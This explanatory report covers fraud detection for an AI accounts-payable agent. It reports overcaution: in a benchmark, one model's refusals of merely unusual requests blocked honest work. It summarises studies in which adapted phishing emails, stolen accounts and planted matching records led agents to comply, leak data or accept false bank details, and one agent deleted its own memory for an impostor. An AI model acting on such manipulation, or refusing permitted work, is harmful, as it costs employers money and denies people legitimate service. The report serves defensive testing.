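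The agent's flags are right 0.9% of the time, more than 20 times the break-even rate. Calling about a day's flagged requests would cost about $1,000 and prevent an average loss of $22,500, assuming that each flagged fraud would cost $50,000 and a call would always expose it. Calling about all 5,000 requests would cost $100,000 to prevent $25,000 in losses, so the company still needs a way to choose which requests to check.

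The company should set the threshold by looking at the extra flags a lower setting would add, because precision averaged over all flags can mislead. The best of Schonlau and colleagues' detectors had a recall of about 30% at a 1% false-positive rate and 70% at 5%. If the agent performed similarly, moving from the 1% rate to the 5% rate would catch one more impostor every five days and raise 1,000 more false alarms in that time. Precision would fall from 0.3% to 0.14%, but the 1,000 extra calls would cost $20,000 and prevent a $50,000 loss, so the lower threshold is better on these figures.

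A surprise score can't replace p in the rule, because p also depends on how likely an impostor would be to make the same request:

odds of fraud = base-rate odds × (probability from an impostor / probability from the real employee)

With one impersonation in 10,000 requests, a $20 check on a $50,000 request pays if an impostor would be more than four times as likely as the employee to send it. Suppose half of all impostors' requests are for changes of bank details. The three employees whose first such requests scored 8.0, 5.6 and 15.6 bits would then come out like this:

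| Employee | Probability from the real employee | Times likelier from an impostor | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced clerk | 0.4% | 125 | 1.2% |
| New clerk | 2% | 25 | 0.25% |
| Experienced engineer | 0.002% | 25,000 | 71% |

All three requests deserve a call, including the new clerk's, which had the lowest surprise score. The company would have to guess what share of impostors ask for new bank details, because it sees too few impostors to measure this. But the new clerk's request would still deserve a call if the true share were 10% instead of the assumed half.

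The same arithmetic weakens the case for using a baseline at all on changes of bank details. Among the 100 most consequential requests a day, each one the agent doesn't flag still has a 0.05% chance of being fraudulent. If a fraud would cost $50,000, that is just above the break-even point, so the company should verify all 100 by phone, and it doesn't need a baseline to do that. A baseline is more useful where there are too many requests to check individually, or where each check costs much more than $20.

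### What the rule leaves out

A check takes the caller's time and can also delay other people. A supplier may wait longer for its money, and an employee who can't log in may lose a morning's work. Checks that annoy people also drive them to work around the agent.

The rule also assumes that checks expose every fraud. If they expose only a share q, the test becomes p · q · L > c. At 50 flags a day, the checks would save more than they cost overall as long as they exposed more than one in 22 of the flagged impostors, which allows for many misses by tired reviewers.

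The larger problem is that q depends on the threshold. The 1,000 extra calls were worth making in theory, but someone who has approved 999 honest requests in a row may approve the next one without listening to the answer. That inattention would also weaken the checks on the original 50 flags. A company that lowers the threshold could therefore stop fewer impostors even though it flags more of them.

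*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is expensive when attackers are rare, and to ignoring the signals, which makes the detector useless.

### Choosing a response

The agent can respond to a flag in at least six ways, not all of which stop the request. They differ in how much they inconvenience an honest employee and in how a thief might get past them.

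| Response | Cost to an honest employee | How a thief might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed and log | None | Moves the money before anyone reads the log |
| Ask for a reason | A minute or two | Invents one |
| Confirm out of band | A phone call | Changes the phone number on file first |
| Require a second approver | A wait for a colleague | Counts on the colleague approving by habit |
| Hold | Hours or days | Claims that the payment is urgent |
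| Refuse | The whole request | Tries another account or channel |

*Proceeding and logging* suits actions that the company can undo, such as a change to a supplier's contact name. It works better if the agent also notifies someone. If a thief controls the requester's mailbox, a notice sent there may reach only the thief, so a copy should go to the requester's superior or to the supplier.

*Asking for a reason* is a weak check if the agent only judges whether the answer sounds plausible, because a thief can reply with reassurances, as some did in the 2019 phishing study. The answer is more useful if it includes something the agent can check. For example, if the manager says the supplier wrote on Monday, the agent can look for the letter, but it should also check who sent it.

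*A second approver* helps only if they check the request independently. Suppose each of two approvers would miss half of all impostors. If they work separately and make unrelated mistakes, only a quarter of impostors get past both. If the second approves because the first did, half still get through.

A *hold* gives the other checks time to work, and the company can apply it to the payment while accepting the rest of the request. The hold also needs a rule for when nobody responds. If the agent releases the payment after 24 hours of silence, a thief can get the money just by waiting. *Refusal* makes sense when a rule forbids the action or a check has failed. Refusing requests just because they are unusual would stop a lot of honest work, as GPT 6.2 Astra's refusals did in DeputyBench.

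The cost rule can help choose between these checks. Suppose a phone call exposes 90% of impostors, and a second approver costs another $40 and catches half of those the call misses. The approver then stops a further 5% of frauds, which is worth the $40 only if p is above 1.6%. The engineer's request would need both checks, while a call would be enough for either clerk's request.

### The call that reassured Arup's employee

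Confirming a request through a different channel isn't enough if the requester chose the channel. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim* (Magramo) reports that, according to police, the employee suspected phishing because the email asked for a secret transaction. He then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues, and put his doubts aside.

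The people on the call were deepfakes, realistic imitations made with AI. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, the South China Morning Post reports in *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. He discovered the fraud when he later checked with head office, according to Fortune (2024).

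The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* (2024), a written reply to a legislator, describes a case that matches Arup's without naming the company. Police believed that the fraudsters had made the video for the fake call in advance from public recordings, so nobody on the call interacted with the employee, and an unexpected question might have exposed the fraud. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message.

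The employee suspected the email without any software, so a baseline that flagged it would only have confirmed his suspicion. He needed to verify the request through a channel the fraudsters didn't control, such as by calling the chief financial officer on a number from the staff directory. With $25.6 million at stake, a $20 call would have been worth making even if the chance of fraud were one in a million. Even after the first transfer, a check could have prevented the other 14.

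Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025) that the fraudsters had not compromised any of the company's systems. The email therefore presumably came from outside the company, and checking its address against the directory might have stopped the fraud before the call.

Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, to test the caller with questions, and to confirm requests for money by phone. The head-turn test will become less useful as deepfakes improve. Greig made a real-time deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software, though he said it wasn't very convincing. Calling a known number doesn't depend on spotting flaws in a fake, because the fraudster would have to answer that number to pass the check.

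An accounts-payable agent could make the employee's mistake without seeing a video. If the message from the finance manager includes a phone number, a link to a ticket or an attached approval, the agent may treat it as independent confirmation even though it came from the same person as the message. The agent should take the phone number from the supplier database as it stood before the request arrived.

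### The password resets at Clorox

A good procedure doesn't help if the person handling the request can skip it. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, suffered a cyberattack in August 2023 that disrupted its production for months. It is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, for $380 million. Carrier Management (2025) links the attack to Scattered Spider, a hacking group that specializes in tricking help desks into handing over credentials.

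The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* (2025) reports Clorox's allegation that a caller posing as an employee asked a help-desk worker for a new password, then said they also lacked the password for the company's private network. Clorox says the worker reset both, then reset the caller's multi-factor authentication, the second step of signing in, when the caller said it wasn't working.

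In further calls the same day, the caller had the second sign-in step and one of the passwords reset again, and the phone number for sign-in codes changed. According to Clorox, nobody ever verified the caller's identity. The attackers then used the same approach to take over an IT security employee's account.

Cognizant denies responsibility and blames Clorox's own security. It says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case proceed, as Atkins reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*.

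Since January 2023, Clorox's rules had required help-desk workers to use a verification tool, or to ask for the employee's username and manager's name if the tool was unavailable. Workers were also supposed to email the employee and the manager after a reset. The email to the manager could have exposed the impostor within hours. The fallback questions were much weaker, because an outsider can often find out both answers.

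A baseline that scored each request separately might have given each one a low anomaly score, since people often forget passwords. One that counted resets per person per day would have flagged the repeated requests. But an honest employee who had lost their phone might also need a new password, a reset of the second sign-in step and a new phone number, all in one morning. The agent couldn't call that employee's usual number, so it would have to ask their manager to confirm the request by video or in person.

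The change of phone number is especially dangerous because it can defeat later checks. If the agent confirms requests by calling the number on file, a thief who has replaced that number will answer. A company should therefore verify a new number through another channel, send a notice to the old one, and keep using the old one to confirm payments for a few days.

If an agent ran the help desk, the company could have ordinary software block every reset until the verification tool confirmed the caller's identity. The agent could still accept a convincing story about a lost phone, but it couldn't carry out the reset without that confirmation. Software could also send the notice to the manager, whether or not the agent judged it necessary.

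## Testing against impersonators who imitate normal work

Once a company has chosen a threshold and decided how the agent should respond to a flag, it needs to test whether the system would stop an impostor. Testing the agent on old phishing emails is easiest and will probably give a reassuring result, but that result means little because the people who wrote the emails knew nothing about the company. A thief with access to the finance manager's mailbox can study the same correspondence used to build the baseline and write a request to match.

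### Attacks that fit the baseline

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, made this point about software that monitors other software. They studied pH, a detector that checks a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. In essence, pH learned which sequences of six consecutive calls were normal for a program and treated unfamiliar sequences as signs of an attack.

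Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and roughly what it has learned as normal. Let A be the set of sequences the detector accepts and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. The attacker can escape detection whenever the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

They called this a mimicry attack. To try one, they took an existing attack that pH detected and had a program search for a version that pH would accept. The first search failed because the attack needed three calls that couldn't be reached using only sequences from the normal records. They then substituted a different harmful action that needed only familiar calls, and the program padded it with calls that had no effect. The result contained no unfamiliar sequences, so even the strictest threshold wouldn't have caught it. The search took a few hours.

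The researchers tested one attack on one program, and they checked the sequence with a similar detector instead of running it against a protected machine. Their result shows that mimicry is possible, but not how often it would work.

The assumption about what the attacker knows also needs adjusting for a company. A program behaves much the same on similar machines, so an attacker can learn what is normal by studying another copy. Payment habits differ between companies, so an outsider would have to guess them, but a thief with access to the manager's mailbox could read most of them there.

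For the accounts-payable agent, A is the set of requests it carries out without a check, and M is the set of requests that would send a supplier's money to the thief. A stricter baseline shrinks A but causes more false alarms. Requiring someone to phone the supplier shrinks M instead, because no message from the manager's account can then move the money by itself.

pH also ignored the details of each call, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the password file. Wagner and Soto recommended recording those details and keeping the description of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. They also asked researchers to analyse, for every new detector, how an attacker might evade it.

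### Emails adapted to the agent

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) measured how much adaptation affects agents that handle email. Each agent read one email at a time and chose an action. It was counted as detecting a phishing email if it reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from it, and as complying if it clicked a link, provided information or drafted an unsafe reply.

Six agents first read phishing emails, mostly from the 2000s, taken from public collections. They detected all of the emails and didn't comply with any. The models may have seen some of these emails in training, which would make the test even easier.

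A language model then wrote new phishing emails from a set of instructions, and another model revised the instructions after seeing how the agent had responded. A revision was kept only if the emails still looked realistic and the agent scored worse. The score put most weight on whether the agent missed the phishing emails and whether it complied with them. The emails had to rely on persuasion and could not use fake system commands. The process ran for 25 rounds against each agent.

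| Agent | Detected, before adaptation | Detected, after | Complied, before | Complied, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 91.7% | 0% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45.5% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on about a dozen phishing emails. The figures after adaptation also come from the attacker's best round, so luck probably makes the attacks look somewhat stronger than they were.

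Claude Sonnet 5 was also the only agent that caught every email adapted to the other five agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught all the emails adapted to itself but only 7 of the 11 adapted to Qwen. A company that tests its agent only with attacks developed against that agent could therefore miss other attacks that work.

Tan and colleagues next wrote a single set of instructions based on what had worked, and used it on nine more agents without adapting it to them. Four of the nine, mostly small or older models, detected under 10% of the phishing emails and complied with over 45%. Qwen-Max did worst, missing all 11 and complying with 10. The other five, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, each detected at least 10 of the 11.

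However, those five also reported between one and five of the nine legitimate emails as phishing. Nine emails are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but these should have been easy to judge because the instructions required legitimate emails to be clearly harmless. The manager's honest message from the airport would be much harder.

### Requests that continue existing work

Tan and colleagues looked for persuasion techniques in 180 tests of adapted emails. Agents were more likely to miss requests framed as the next step in work already under way (correlation 0.24) and less likely to miss requests that used urgency (−0.20) or authority (−0.15). All three correlations were weak.

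A small experiment gives better evidence. GPT-5.4 detected 3 of 12 emails written with the shared instructions. It detected 7 of 12 when the instructions no longer called for continuing existing work, and all 12 when they called for authority and urgency instead. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 8, 11 and 12 under the same three conditions.

This is a problem for detectors such as BEC-Guard that learned to look for urgent phrases, because an attacker can leave them out. A calm tone could then make a fraudulent request look safer, as the matching domains did in PhishNChips.

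The agents in *AgentPhishing* saw single emails and had no organizational history, so they couldn't check whether the earlier work had ever taken place. If a message mentions a ticket or a call last Thursday, the accounts-payable agent can look for a record of it. This check would expose an outsider who invented the conversation, but not a thief who replies within a genuine one.

### Attacks from a colleague's real account

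The recipients in the Enron simulation by Miao and colleagues had a history to consult, but their AUC fell from 0.81 for random targets to 0.46 when the attacker controlled the account of a manager's manager. The AUC was 0.62 for attacks between teammates and 0.52 for attacks between liaisons, who handle contact between different units.

Recipients missed more attacks than these scores suggest. Each recipient gave a yes-or-no verdict, so the AUC is the average of recall and the share of legitimate emails the recipient accepted. The reported false-positive rate was 4.2%, which would mean 212 false alarms a day at the invented company. Recall was 67% for random colleagues and 51.5% for frequent contacts. At the same false-positive rate, an AUC of 0.52 implies that liaisons caught only about 9% of attacks. Catching none would give an AUC of 0.48, and the senior managers' score was lower than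 that, so recipients of their emails must also have rejected more legitimate mail.

Reading past correspondence helped the attackers considerably. Frequent contacts missed 21% of attacks when the attacker had read no past emails and 48.5% when the attacker had read ten. Two conventional detectors that had done well on public phishing collections missed at least 95% of attacks when the attacker had read past emails.

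Detection also depended on the attacker's goal. Frequent contacts caught every attempt to steal a password but missed 11 of 12 requests that only asked for information. A thief could use such requests to learn how the company handles payments before asking for one.

The recipients ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. Each setting had 100 phishing emails, but they came from only ten attackers or pairs of colleagues, so the results are less certain than they would be with 100 independent emails.

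The two studies seem to conflict on authority, which made attacks easier to detect in *AgentPhishing* but helped them in the Enron simulation. This is probably because Tan and colleagues measured authoritative wording, while the Enron attackers controlled a manager's real account. A case in *ClawSafety* also suggests that rank alone isn't enough. An agent gave protected information to someone posing as the company's treasurer, who handled that kind of work, but refused someone posing as the chief financial officer. The agent seems to have considered whether the person would plausibly make the request. A baseline makes a similar comparison, so a thief who can choose which account to steal will choose one whose owner would plausibly make the request.

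A score based on past contact might help catch impersonators posing as liaisons and senior managers, the cases where the simulated recipients did worst. Liaisons and senior managers write to these recipients less often than teammates do, so the score would rate messages in their names as more unusual. It would also flag their genuine messages. Miao and colleagues didn't test such a score.

### Records the impostor can't write

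A language model can easily imitate someone's writing. Miao and colleagues compared emails from their simulated employees with the real employees' emails, after removing subject lines and signatures. For 34% of the simulated employees, the closest match among 149 people was the person being simulated, and for 68% that person was among the five closest. A single random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. Some of the resemblance may come from subject matter instead of style, but an impersonator can copy subject matter too.

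Routine is also easy to imitate. One technique Wagner and Soto describe is to wait until the harmful action would look normal. A thief could wait for month-end, for example.

Records outside the message are harder to fake, as *ClawSafety* found while developing its attacks. In one version, a realistically worded email from a trusted colleague's address asked an agent to change payment details to false ones that looked genuine. The agent compared them with five other records, which agreed with one another but not with the email, and flagged the request as business email compromise. Planting the false details in one file also failed, because the agent noticed that the file disagreed with the rest.

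The attack succeeded only when all five records the agent compared, including meeting notes and a list of payees, contained the false details. Few thieves could alter that many records, but the agent was wrong to count them without considering who could have written them. If the manager's account can edit all five, a thief who controls it can put the same false details in each.

| Evidence for the request | What an impostor needs to fake it |
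|---|---|
| The manager's writing style | Some of the manager's past emails |
| The usual time and routine | Access to the mailbox, and patience |
| A reply inside a genuine conversation | The manager's account |
| A supporting message from a colleague | A second account |
| The supplier's record from before the request | Earlier access to the supplier database |
| The supplier's answer on a phone number already on file | The supplier's phone, or an accomplice there |

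Most of what a baseline learns about a person belongs in the first three rows, and a thief can imitate all three with one stolen mailbox. The baseline still makes the thief's work harder, because a careless thief will get something wrong. Even a supporting message from a colleague is weak evidence. In the Enron simulation, adding one from a second stolen account raised the share of missed attacks from 48.5% to 75%, and using three to five accounts didn't raise it further.

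The agent also has to make the comparison every time. In *ClawSafety*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 challenged two web pages that contained instructions to change a record, but it accepted a page that only described a record as wrong. These were only three cases. Ordinary software could compare bank details with the supplier database however the request was worded.

### A test protocol

A company can test its own agent in six steps.

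1. *Freeze the whole system.* Test the agent with its actual rules, tools, baseline and threshold, on a copy of the company's systems where no money can move. A model's published score isn't enough. In *ClawSafety*, email attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 45% of the time in one agent framework and 62.5% in another.

2. *Hold out legitimate oddities.* Collect honest requests that looked strange, such as those from travelling managers, people covering for sick colleagues, or suppliers whose bank had closed. Nobody should use them to build the baseline or choose the threshold. If there are too few, staff can write more from real situations. Replay a month of ordinary requests as well, and keep the two sets separate, because thousands of routine invoices would hide a high false-alarm rate on the odd ones. The company needs a legal justification for reusing employees' requests in this way.

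3. *Give attackers different amounts of knowledge.* Testers should play at least four kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | What the tester has |
|---|---|
| Outsider | Public information about staff and suppliers |
| Mailbox thief | The manager's account and past email |
| Informed thief | The same, plus the agent's rules and the features in the baseline |
| Well-placed thief | All of that, plus a second account or a shared record that the agent reads |

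4. *Let the attackers practise, then score new attempts.* Give each tester a fixed number of tries, with feedback on whether the agent complied, and count only fresh requests made afterwards. This avoids reporting the attacker's luckiest round. Include attacks that worked on other agents, since Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse on those than on its own.

5. *Test during long working sessions.* On eight financial cases in *ClawSafety*, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50% of the time in conversations of ten turns and 77.5% in conversations of 64 turns. A test that starts a new conversation for every email could make the agent look safer than it is.

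6. *Report both error rates at the same threshold.* Give recall for each kind of attacker, and separate false-positive rates for ordinary and odd requests. Also count how many fraudulent payments the agent would have sent, because missing an attack and obeying it are different failures. Grok 4.20 missed 83% of the emails adapted to it but complied with only 25%.

Measuring both recall and the false-positive rate takes many tests. An agent that catches 11 of 11 attacks could still have a true recall of only about 72%. Showing that the false-positive rate is probably below 1% takes about 300 ordinary requests with no false alarms. Replaying a month of requests easily provides that many, but staging a few hundred different attacks takes much more work, and variations on the same story shouldn't count as separate attacks.

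The company should also repeat the tests with the baseline switched off to measure how much it helps. If the baseline helps against the mailbox thief but not the informed thief, its protection depends on secrecy, which is unreliable because the company may have to tell its employees what data the baseline uses.

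## Keeping the baseline current as work changes

A test result describes the company as it was on the day of the test. As the company's work changes afterwards, the first sign is usually a rise in false alarms. *ACORN-IDS* (2026), a paper on network attacks, found that detectors with a fixed model of normal got steadily worse as normal traffic changed.

### Kinds of change

| Change | What goes wrong | Where the company could learn of it |
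|---|---|---|
| A person changes role | Their history describes the old job | Staff directory |
| A team reorganizes | Peer groups are out of date, and people deal with new colleagues and suppliers | Organization chart |
| The season turns | Year-end work looks strange because it happens once a year | Calendar and last year's records |
| IT replaces a tool | The same work leaves different traces in the logs | IT change schedule |
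| The whole organization shifts at once | Almost everyone looks anomalous | Management's announcement |

Smaller changes happen all the time. *Hopper* (2021), which looks for intruders moving between a company's computers, found that tens of thousands of logins connected users and machines that rarely interact. Some had harmless causes, such as on-call duty or an employee returning from a long vacation.

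*Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026), a paper on phishing detection, classifies drift by which of two probabilities changes. P(x) is how common each kind of event is, and P(y|x) is the chance that an event of that kind is an attack. Either or both can change. A year-end rush of invoices changes P(x). If thieves start sending twice as many fake requests that look routine, P(y|x) doubles for routine-looking requests, but P(x) barely changes because fakes are rare.

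A baseline learns only P(x), so it can't detect the thieves' change. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes this kind of drift as harder to observe and more damaging. The company would have to learn of the change from confirmed frauds or warnings from banks and police.

### The move to remote work in 2020

In March 2020 many organizations sent staff home within days. Dark Reading's *When All Behavior Is Abnormal, How Do We Detect Anomalies?* asked whether baselines could work at all in those conditions. Searches found no study that measured a behavioural detector's false alarms before and after the move, so the evidence is indirect.

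The closest evidence is Proofpoint's *Data-Driven Tips for Managing Insider Threats with a Remote Workforce* (2020), which ranks insider-threat signals among its customers. Exporting company data by file download rose from 34th to 12th, and using cloud file-sharing services rose from 15th to 3rd. Honest people do both more often when they work from home. But ranks don't show how much the activity grew, and Proofpoint, which sells monitoring software, doesn't say how much of it was legitimate.

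*The Lockdown Effect* (2020) found that traffic on virtual private networks (VPNs), which staff use to reach their employer's systems from home, rose significantly during working hours. The rise appeared only when the researchers identified VPNs by domain name; when they used standard port numbers, they saw almost no change. A baseline that relied on port numbers would have missed this sign of the move to remote work.

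At a university in Turin, firewall events involving remote desktops more than doubled in the first week of lockdown, according to *Campus Traffic and e-Learning during COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). The increase was not just a harmless effect of remote work, because attackers had found the many remote-desktop servers the university had just switched on and were trying to get in.

Similar drops in activity can also have different causes. *Measuring the Internet during Covid-19 to Evaluate Work-from-Home* (2021) describes a group of internet addresses in the United Arab Emirates where the daily rise and fall in activity stopped on 20 March 2020, probably because of a lockdown. In another group, the number of active addresses fell from about 100 to zero in mid-February. The researchers thought this was a network outage or a provider moving its users to other addresses.

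### Updating with a moving average

The simplest way to keep a baseline current is to blend in a little new behaviour each week:

b(t) = 0.95 · b(t−1) + 0.05 · x(t)

Here x(t) is this week's activity, such as the number of payment changes a team requests, and b(t) is the updated baseline. Suppose the agent raises an alarm when activity exceeds three times the previous week's baseline. A team that usually makes 10 requests a week takes over other teams' work in a reorganization, and its requests jump to 40 a week.

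| Week | Requests | Previous baseline | Alarm level | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10.0 | 30.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 40 | 11.5 | 34.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 40 | 12.9 | 38.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 40 | 14.3 | 42.8 | No |

The team does nothing wrong but sets off alarms for three weeks. If another team's requests grow by 5% a week, the baseline rises with them, so the requests settle at twice the baseline and never raise an alarm. After a year, that team is making 126 requests a week, 12.6 times as many as when it started.

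In general, steady growth settles at 1 + g/a times the previous baseline, where g is the weekly growth rate and a is the weight of the newest week. Changing a fixes one problem and worsens the other:

| Weight of newest week | False alarms after a fourfold jump | Activity growing 5% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 week | Never raises an alarm |
| 0.05 | 3 weeks | Never raises an alarm |
| 0.01 | 12 weeks | First alarm in week 28, at 3.9 times the original level |

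Fast updating also means that last year's work counts for little in the baseline, so the year-end rush looks new every year. With a weight of 0.05, a week from a year ago counts for only 7% as much as the newest week, compared with 59% with a weight of 0.01.

### Poisoning and the limits of quarantine

Poisoning means feeding a baseline misleading behaviour so that it accepts what it should flag. Fast updating makes this easier because a thief or dishonest employee can change an account's behaviour gradually as the baseline adapts. A slowly updated baseline keeps accepting habits that the company gave up long ago. It also produces many false alarms after an honest change, which may lead staff to ignore alarms or raise the threshold.

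*When Normality Shifts* (2026) describes the same dilemma for anomaly detection in general. A detector must adapt to avoid flagging valid new behaviour, but if it adapts to every new event, anomalies contaminate its model of normal. *METANOIA* (2025) finds it infeasible to avoid this problem either by adding training data without limit or by strictly constraining what users do.

Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, propose a compromise for login records, based on work at the bank Wells Fargo. They recompute the baseline daily from the last 14 days but leave out any flagged event until someone resolves it. Events an expert confirms as harmless go back into the baseline, and malicious ones stay out permanently.

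This quarantine keeps a flagged attack from becoming part of the baseline, but it wouldn't affect the team growing at 5% a week, because nothing that team does is ever flagged. If reviewers fell behind after the reorganization, the quarantine would also prolong the alarms. Every week's 40 requests would be in quarantine, so the baseline would stay at 10 until somebody cleared those requests.

A fixed reference baseline handles gradual change better. The company keeps an approved copy of the baseline from, say, the start of the year, and compares new activity with both that copy and the moving average. With the same threefold limit, the growing team would set off an alarm in week 23. The reorganized team would set one off every week until someone approved a new reference, so the company needs someone who can find out why the work changed. That person shouldn't be the one whose activity is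 under review.

### Detecting that normal has shifted

Instead of updating continuously, a company can wait for evidence that normal behaviour has changed. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, built an early system of this kind, called OWAD. It works in four steps:

1. *Calibrate the scores.* OWAD converts the detector's raw scores into values that it can compare across periods.
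2. *Test for a shift.* It compares the scores of old events, which staff have already checked, with those of new events. A statistical test estimates whether the difference could be chance.
3. *Explain the shift.* It picks a small set of new events that accounts for most of the difference, and a person checks them for attacks.
4. *Adapt.* It trains the detector on the approved events while limiting changes to the parts of the model that matter most for old behaviour that is still valid.

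They tried it for 18 weeks on system logs from a large Chinese power company. These are the numbers of false alarms on three representative devices:

| Device | Week 1 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 79 | No update |
| B | 45 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,103 | 98 |

On device B, the number of users and their use of a file-transfer service had changed greatly. On device C, a system update had changed the order in which programs started. An operator took about half an hour to check the selected events for one device.

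The reduction in false alarms is impressive, but the logs contained no known attacks, so Han and colleagues couldn't measure whether updating the detector made it miss more attacks. The test also detected no shift on device A, even though false alarms there had risen more than fivefold.

OWAD's protection against forgetting may not be reliable either. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) tested OWAD on data from an enterprise network and reports that its F1 score fell to 15% because it forgot earlier knowledge. The paper also reports 96% recall on historical data for DriftXpert, a competing system it introduces, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

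A cheaper check for a shift is the population stability index, which Ghantasala and colleagues suggest computing on anomaly scores from consecutive periods:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 90% of last month's requests had low scores, 9% medium and 1% high, and this month the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%. The index is 0.11, and a common rule of thumb is to investigate anything above 0.1. The index helps detect a merger or a new payment system, but it would hardly change if one account were stolen, since an average employee at the invented company sends only 2.5 of its 5,000 daily requests.

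How the company responds to a shift also matters. Ghantasala and colleagues recalibrate the alert threshold so that the number of alerts matches what reviewers can handle. After a merger, when many honest requests look odd, this would raise the threshold and let a moderately odd fraud through. Their experiment also gives little reassurance about detection in general. On real attacks staged by a test team, a reduced version of their system had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.76 for two simple methods, and they do not claim that it detects attacks better than existing approaches.

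*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) simulated a merger or system migration while an insider was stealing data. The average detection time stayed within bounds, but false positives grew the longer the changed conditions lasted. The simulation changed honest behaviour only once and left the attack the same, so it didn't cover an insider who exploits the disruption.

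### Telling the baseline what changed

Records from personnel and project systems can show why work patterns have changed before the change triggers alarms. Ghantasala and colleagues include a store of known business events in their design, such as quarter-end jobs and planned migrations. Splunk says that one of its models can use people's work-from-home status to form peer groups, and that this can help reduce false alarms.

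When the experienced engineer moves to accounts, updating the directory from a personnel feed lowers the surprise score for a first change of bank details from 15.6 bits to 8.0. If the baseline also discards the engineer's old history, the score falls to 5.6 bits, the same as for a new clerk. The lower score prevents a false alarm, but it also makes an attacker who steals the account in the weeks after the transfer harder to detect, so the extra approval suggested for new staff makes sense here too.

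Directory and calendar feeds miss informal arrangements. For example, the directory usually doesn't change when a manager covers for a sick colleague. The requester may also control the feed, as managers do with their own travel calendars. A calendar entry can lower the anomaly score of a request made at an odd hour, but a phone call should still confirm a supplier's new bank details.

### Learning from corrections

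Feedback on flagged events can also update the baseline. Splunk describes a system in which analysts tag false positives so the model can suppress similar alerts. In Adobe's *Using User Behavior Analytics to Detect Authentication Anomalies*, users say whether an unusual event was legitimate, and the company adjusts the model based on their answers. An attacker who controls the account and can answer the question will say the event was legitimate.

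Honest feedback is also biased, because it covers only what the detector flagged and leaves out frauds that nobody noticed. Reviewers may also mark alerts as harmless out of habit, and their accuracy would rarely reveal it. At the 0.9% precision calculated for the invented company, a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right about 99% of the time, and the model would learn to suppress the few alerts that mattered.

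Han and colleagues measured a related problem on logs from a supercomputer. Compared with an unchanged detector, one that learned from its corrected mistakes missed fewer anomalies (105 instead of 135) but raised more false alarms (3,350 instead of 2,404). They explain that mistakes are a poor sample of the new normal behaviour, so a model that learns only from them doesn't learn what most events now look like. OWAD, which used examples chosen to represent the whole shift in behaviour, raised 1,491 false alarms and missed 120 anomalies.

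Checking a random sample of unflagged requests would give a fairer picture of ordinary work, but it would almost never find a fraud. If one request in 10,000 is an impersonation and the agent flags 90% of them, someone who checks ten unflagged requests a day would find a missed impersonation about once in 40 years. The company therefore needs to repeat its staged attacks after each major update and keep the previous version of the baseline in case the new one does worse.

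### Protecting what the agent remembers

An agent that keeps notes between conversations has a second, informal baseline. If it writes down that "the manager confirmed the supplier's new bank details", it may treat this as a fact next month, even if the only evidence was a message from an account that a thief controlled. *Agents of Chaos* reports that the agent Ash deleted its own memory files for an impostor, which shows how exposed such notes can be.

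Attackers can also go after the files that tell an agent how to behave. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists modifying an agent's configuration as a known technique. The same precautions suit both kinds of file:

- Software outside the model should control who can change standing instructions and the counts behind the surprise score.
- Each note should record who supplied the information, through which channel, and whether anyone confirmed it.
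- Unconfirmed notes should expire.
- The company should keep dated copies, so that it can undo everything a compromised account added.

The last precaution depends on the second, because the company can't remove a thief's entries if it doesn't know which ones they are. Deleting an entry isn't enough if the agent has since used it to write others.

### When staff write with AI and delegate to agents

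The spread of AI tools is another shift now affecting office work across whole organizations. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work, and 61% had avoided revealing it.

An employee's writing style changes abruptly when they start using an AI writing assistant, so a system like IdentityMailer would probably flag their genuine messages at first. Even after it adapted, it might have trouble telling the employee from colleagues who use the same assistant, because they may write alike.

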